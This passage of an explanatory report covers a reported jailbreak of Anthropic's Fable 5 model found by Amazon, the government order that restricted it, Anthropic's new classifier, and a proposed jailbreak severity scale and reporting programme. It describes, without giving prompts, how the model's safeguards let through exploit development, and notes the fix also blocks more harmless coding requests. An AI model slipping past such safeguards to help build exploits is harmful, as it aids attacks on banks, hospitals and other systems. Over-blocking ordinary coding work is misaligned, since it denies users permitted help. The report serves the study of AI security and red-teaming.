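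Anthropic's own rules make the exploit code harder to dismiss. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block. The classifiers are allowed to let through requests to find flaws that other models can also find. But the list includes exploit development, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. On that reading, Amazon found a safeguard failing to block something it should have blocked, even if the result was of little use to an attacker.

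### The officials' case

Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly issued the order. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. At least five companies besides Amazon had called officials about the model.

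The officials had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. A company with strong security researchers had found a gap in those safeguards within two days, and officials couldn't yet know how large it was. Anthropic would have lost some revenue and goodwill during a short pause, but a serious jailbreak left open could have exposed banks or hospitals to attack.

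This argument supports a short pause of Fable 5 better than it supports the order. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards by design, and its users were vetted organisations that were given it to find and fix flaws, so a gap in Fable's safeguards was no new reason to take Mythos away from them.

Other worries may explain why the order went further. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group of using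 Amazon's jailbreak, but Semafor didn't know what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

The administration was also in a political fight with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to give the Pentagon permission for every lawful use of its models, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Sacks, who had previously accused the company of fear-mongering, denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

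### The case against the order

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the government had applied. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps, so recalling a model over one such gap would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. It had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public.

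Moussouris went further and argued that Fable 5's responses were appropriate. In her view, Amazon's requests were ordinary defensive work, and no company could block them without making the model worse at repairing software. She had dealt with overly broad export rules before. A 2013 international agreement restricted "intrusion software" in terms that also covered people who report and fix flaws, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

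Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer and gave her the report, so it may have expected a sympathetic reading. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that doesn't answer her technical points.

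The open letter, organised by Stamos, had more than 40 signatures on its first evening and more than 120 later. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Defense One (2026), they also asked for a democratic process for making AI rules, and for enforcement that gives companies time to fix problems. Many signatories use AI models in their work and wanted Fable 5 back. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's report. The letter is therefore weak evidence about what Amazon had found, though it is good evidence that defenders valued the model.

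The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers Congress hadn't designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. Courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, which could have given Anthropic another argument.

### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

Amazon said only that governments often ask it for advice on security because it is a leading cloud provider, and that it doesn't share the details. GeekWire reported that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud service and was one of the first Glasswing partners.

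These ties gave Amazon a financial reason to keep the matter quiet, which makes it less likely that it invented or exaggerated the problem to hurt Anthropic. They don't explain why Jassy went to the government while Anthropic was still dealing with the report. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. The government restricted only Anthropic's, and an official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

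### The filter that ended the ban

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, part of the department that restricted Fable 5 thought highly of the safeguards on the restricted version.

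The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure, so customers can't compare the increase with the 99%. Moussouris was wrong that the behaviour couldn't be blocked, but she correctly predicted that a fix would weaken the model for defenders.

The benefit is probably small. A blocked request still goes to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same answer from the older model. Anthropic also said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without a jailbreak.

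### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Even experts can work much faster |
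| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The scorer adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents a problem several times worse than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer may raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes worse when combined with another, but may not lower it.

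Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a free logging component used in a huge number of Java programs. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very high and the jailbreak could have reached the critical level. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, but the scorer could have raised the level because the flaw was serious, hard to find and in widely used software.

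If someone used the same kind of jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the result would be CJS-0, even if the jailbreak were public or worked on the first try. The model would do the same thing as in the earlier case, but the capability gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

By the same rule, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. The most important criterion in Anthropic's proposed scale is thus the argument it had used against the order. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* described the company as trying to write rules for the whole industry. The criterion is still sensible, since a jailbreak that only reproduces what a free tool does is rarely an emergency.

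### Weak points in the scale

The draft doesn't appoint an independent scorer. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to find that other tools can do what the jailbroken model did. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because the developer can score the four criteria low from the start. Scorers may also disagree when they use an established scale, as Microsoft and the US government's vulnerability database did over EchoLeak's CVSS score.

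A score also depends on what the testers try. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which let them check the answers. But a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell might also find an unknown flaw, and a scorer who looked only at the Log4Shell result would record no capability gain. To measure the gain properly, testers would have to use the jailbreak on difficult code whose flaws nobody knows, which takes longer and could uncover flaws that are dangerous to publish.

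Other companies' weak safeguards can also lower the score. If jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a rival model both unlocked the same dangerous ability, each company could point to the other's model and report no capability gain, and neither would have an urgent reason to act. FAR.AI's results suggest that attackers often have an easier model to turn to. The scale measures how much danger one more jailbreak adds, which helps in deciding what to fix first but can hide a problem that several companies share.

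Keeping a jailbreak secret lowers its discoverability score. That makes sense for a technique that took months of work, but someone else may find it independently, as happened with the attack that extracted parameters from OpenAI's models. Publishing a jailbreak also raises its official severity, which could tempt a researcher to publish if a company has ignored their report.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar system, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It also has four components, each scored from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Otherwise, a jailbreak offering very little could get a high total just by being broad, easy and public. The forum says a company's ordinary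 policies and security ratings should cover a jailbreak that scores zero, which may still be harmful. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Its members make the models whose jailbreaks would be rated, so it is still an open question who should do the scoring.

### The new reporting programme

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened its unpaid programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's older bounty covers only universal jailbreaks, so a narrow finding like Amazon's wouldn't have qualified. Ways to reveal Claude's system prompt, part of what Pliny posted, don't count as cyber jailbreaks, because Anthropic publishes those prompts itself.

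Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start putting temporary protections in place immediately if it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them.

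No results from the programme appear to be public, including how many reports Anthropic has received, how it scored them or how long it took to respond. Independent researchers can use the programme to report a narrow jailbreak, but it wouldn't have prevented the June shutdown by itself, because Amazon had no trouble reaching Anthropic. The two companies and the government disagreed about how much the finding mattered, and the severity scale can settle such a dispute only if officials accept the score.
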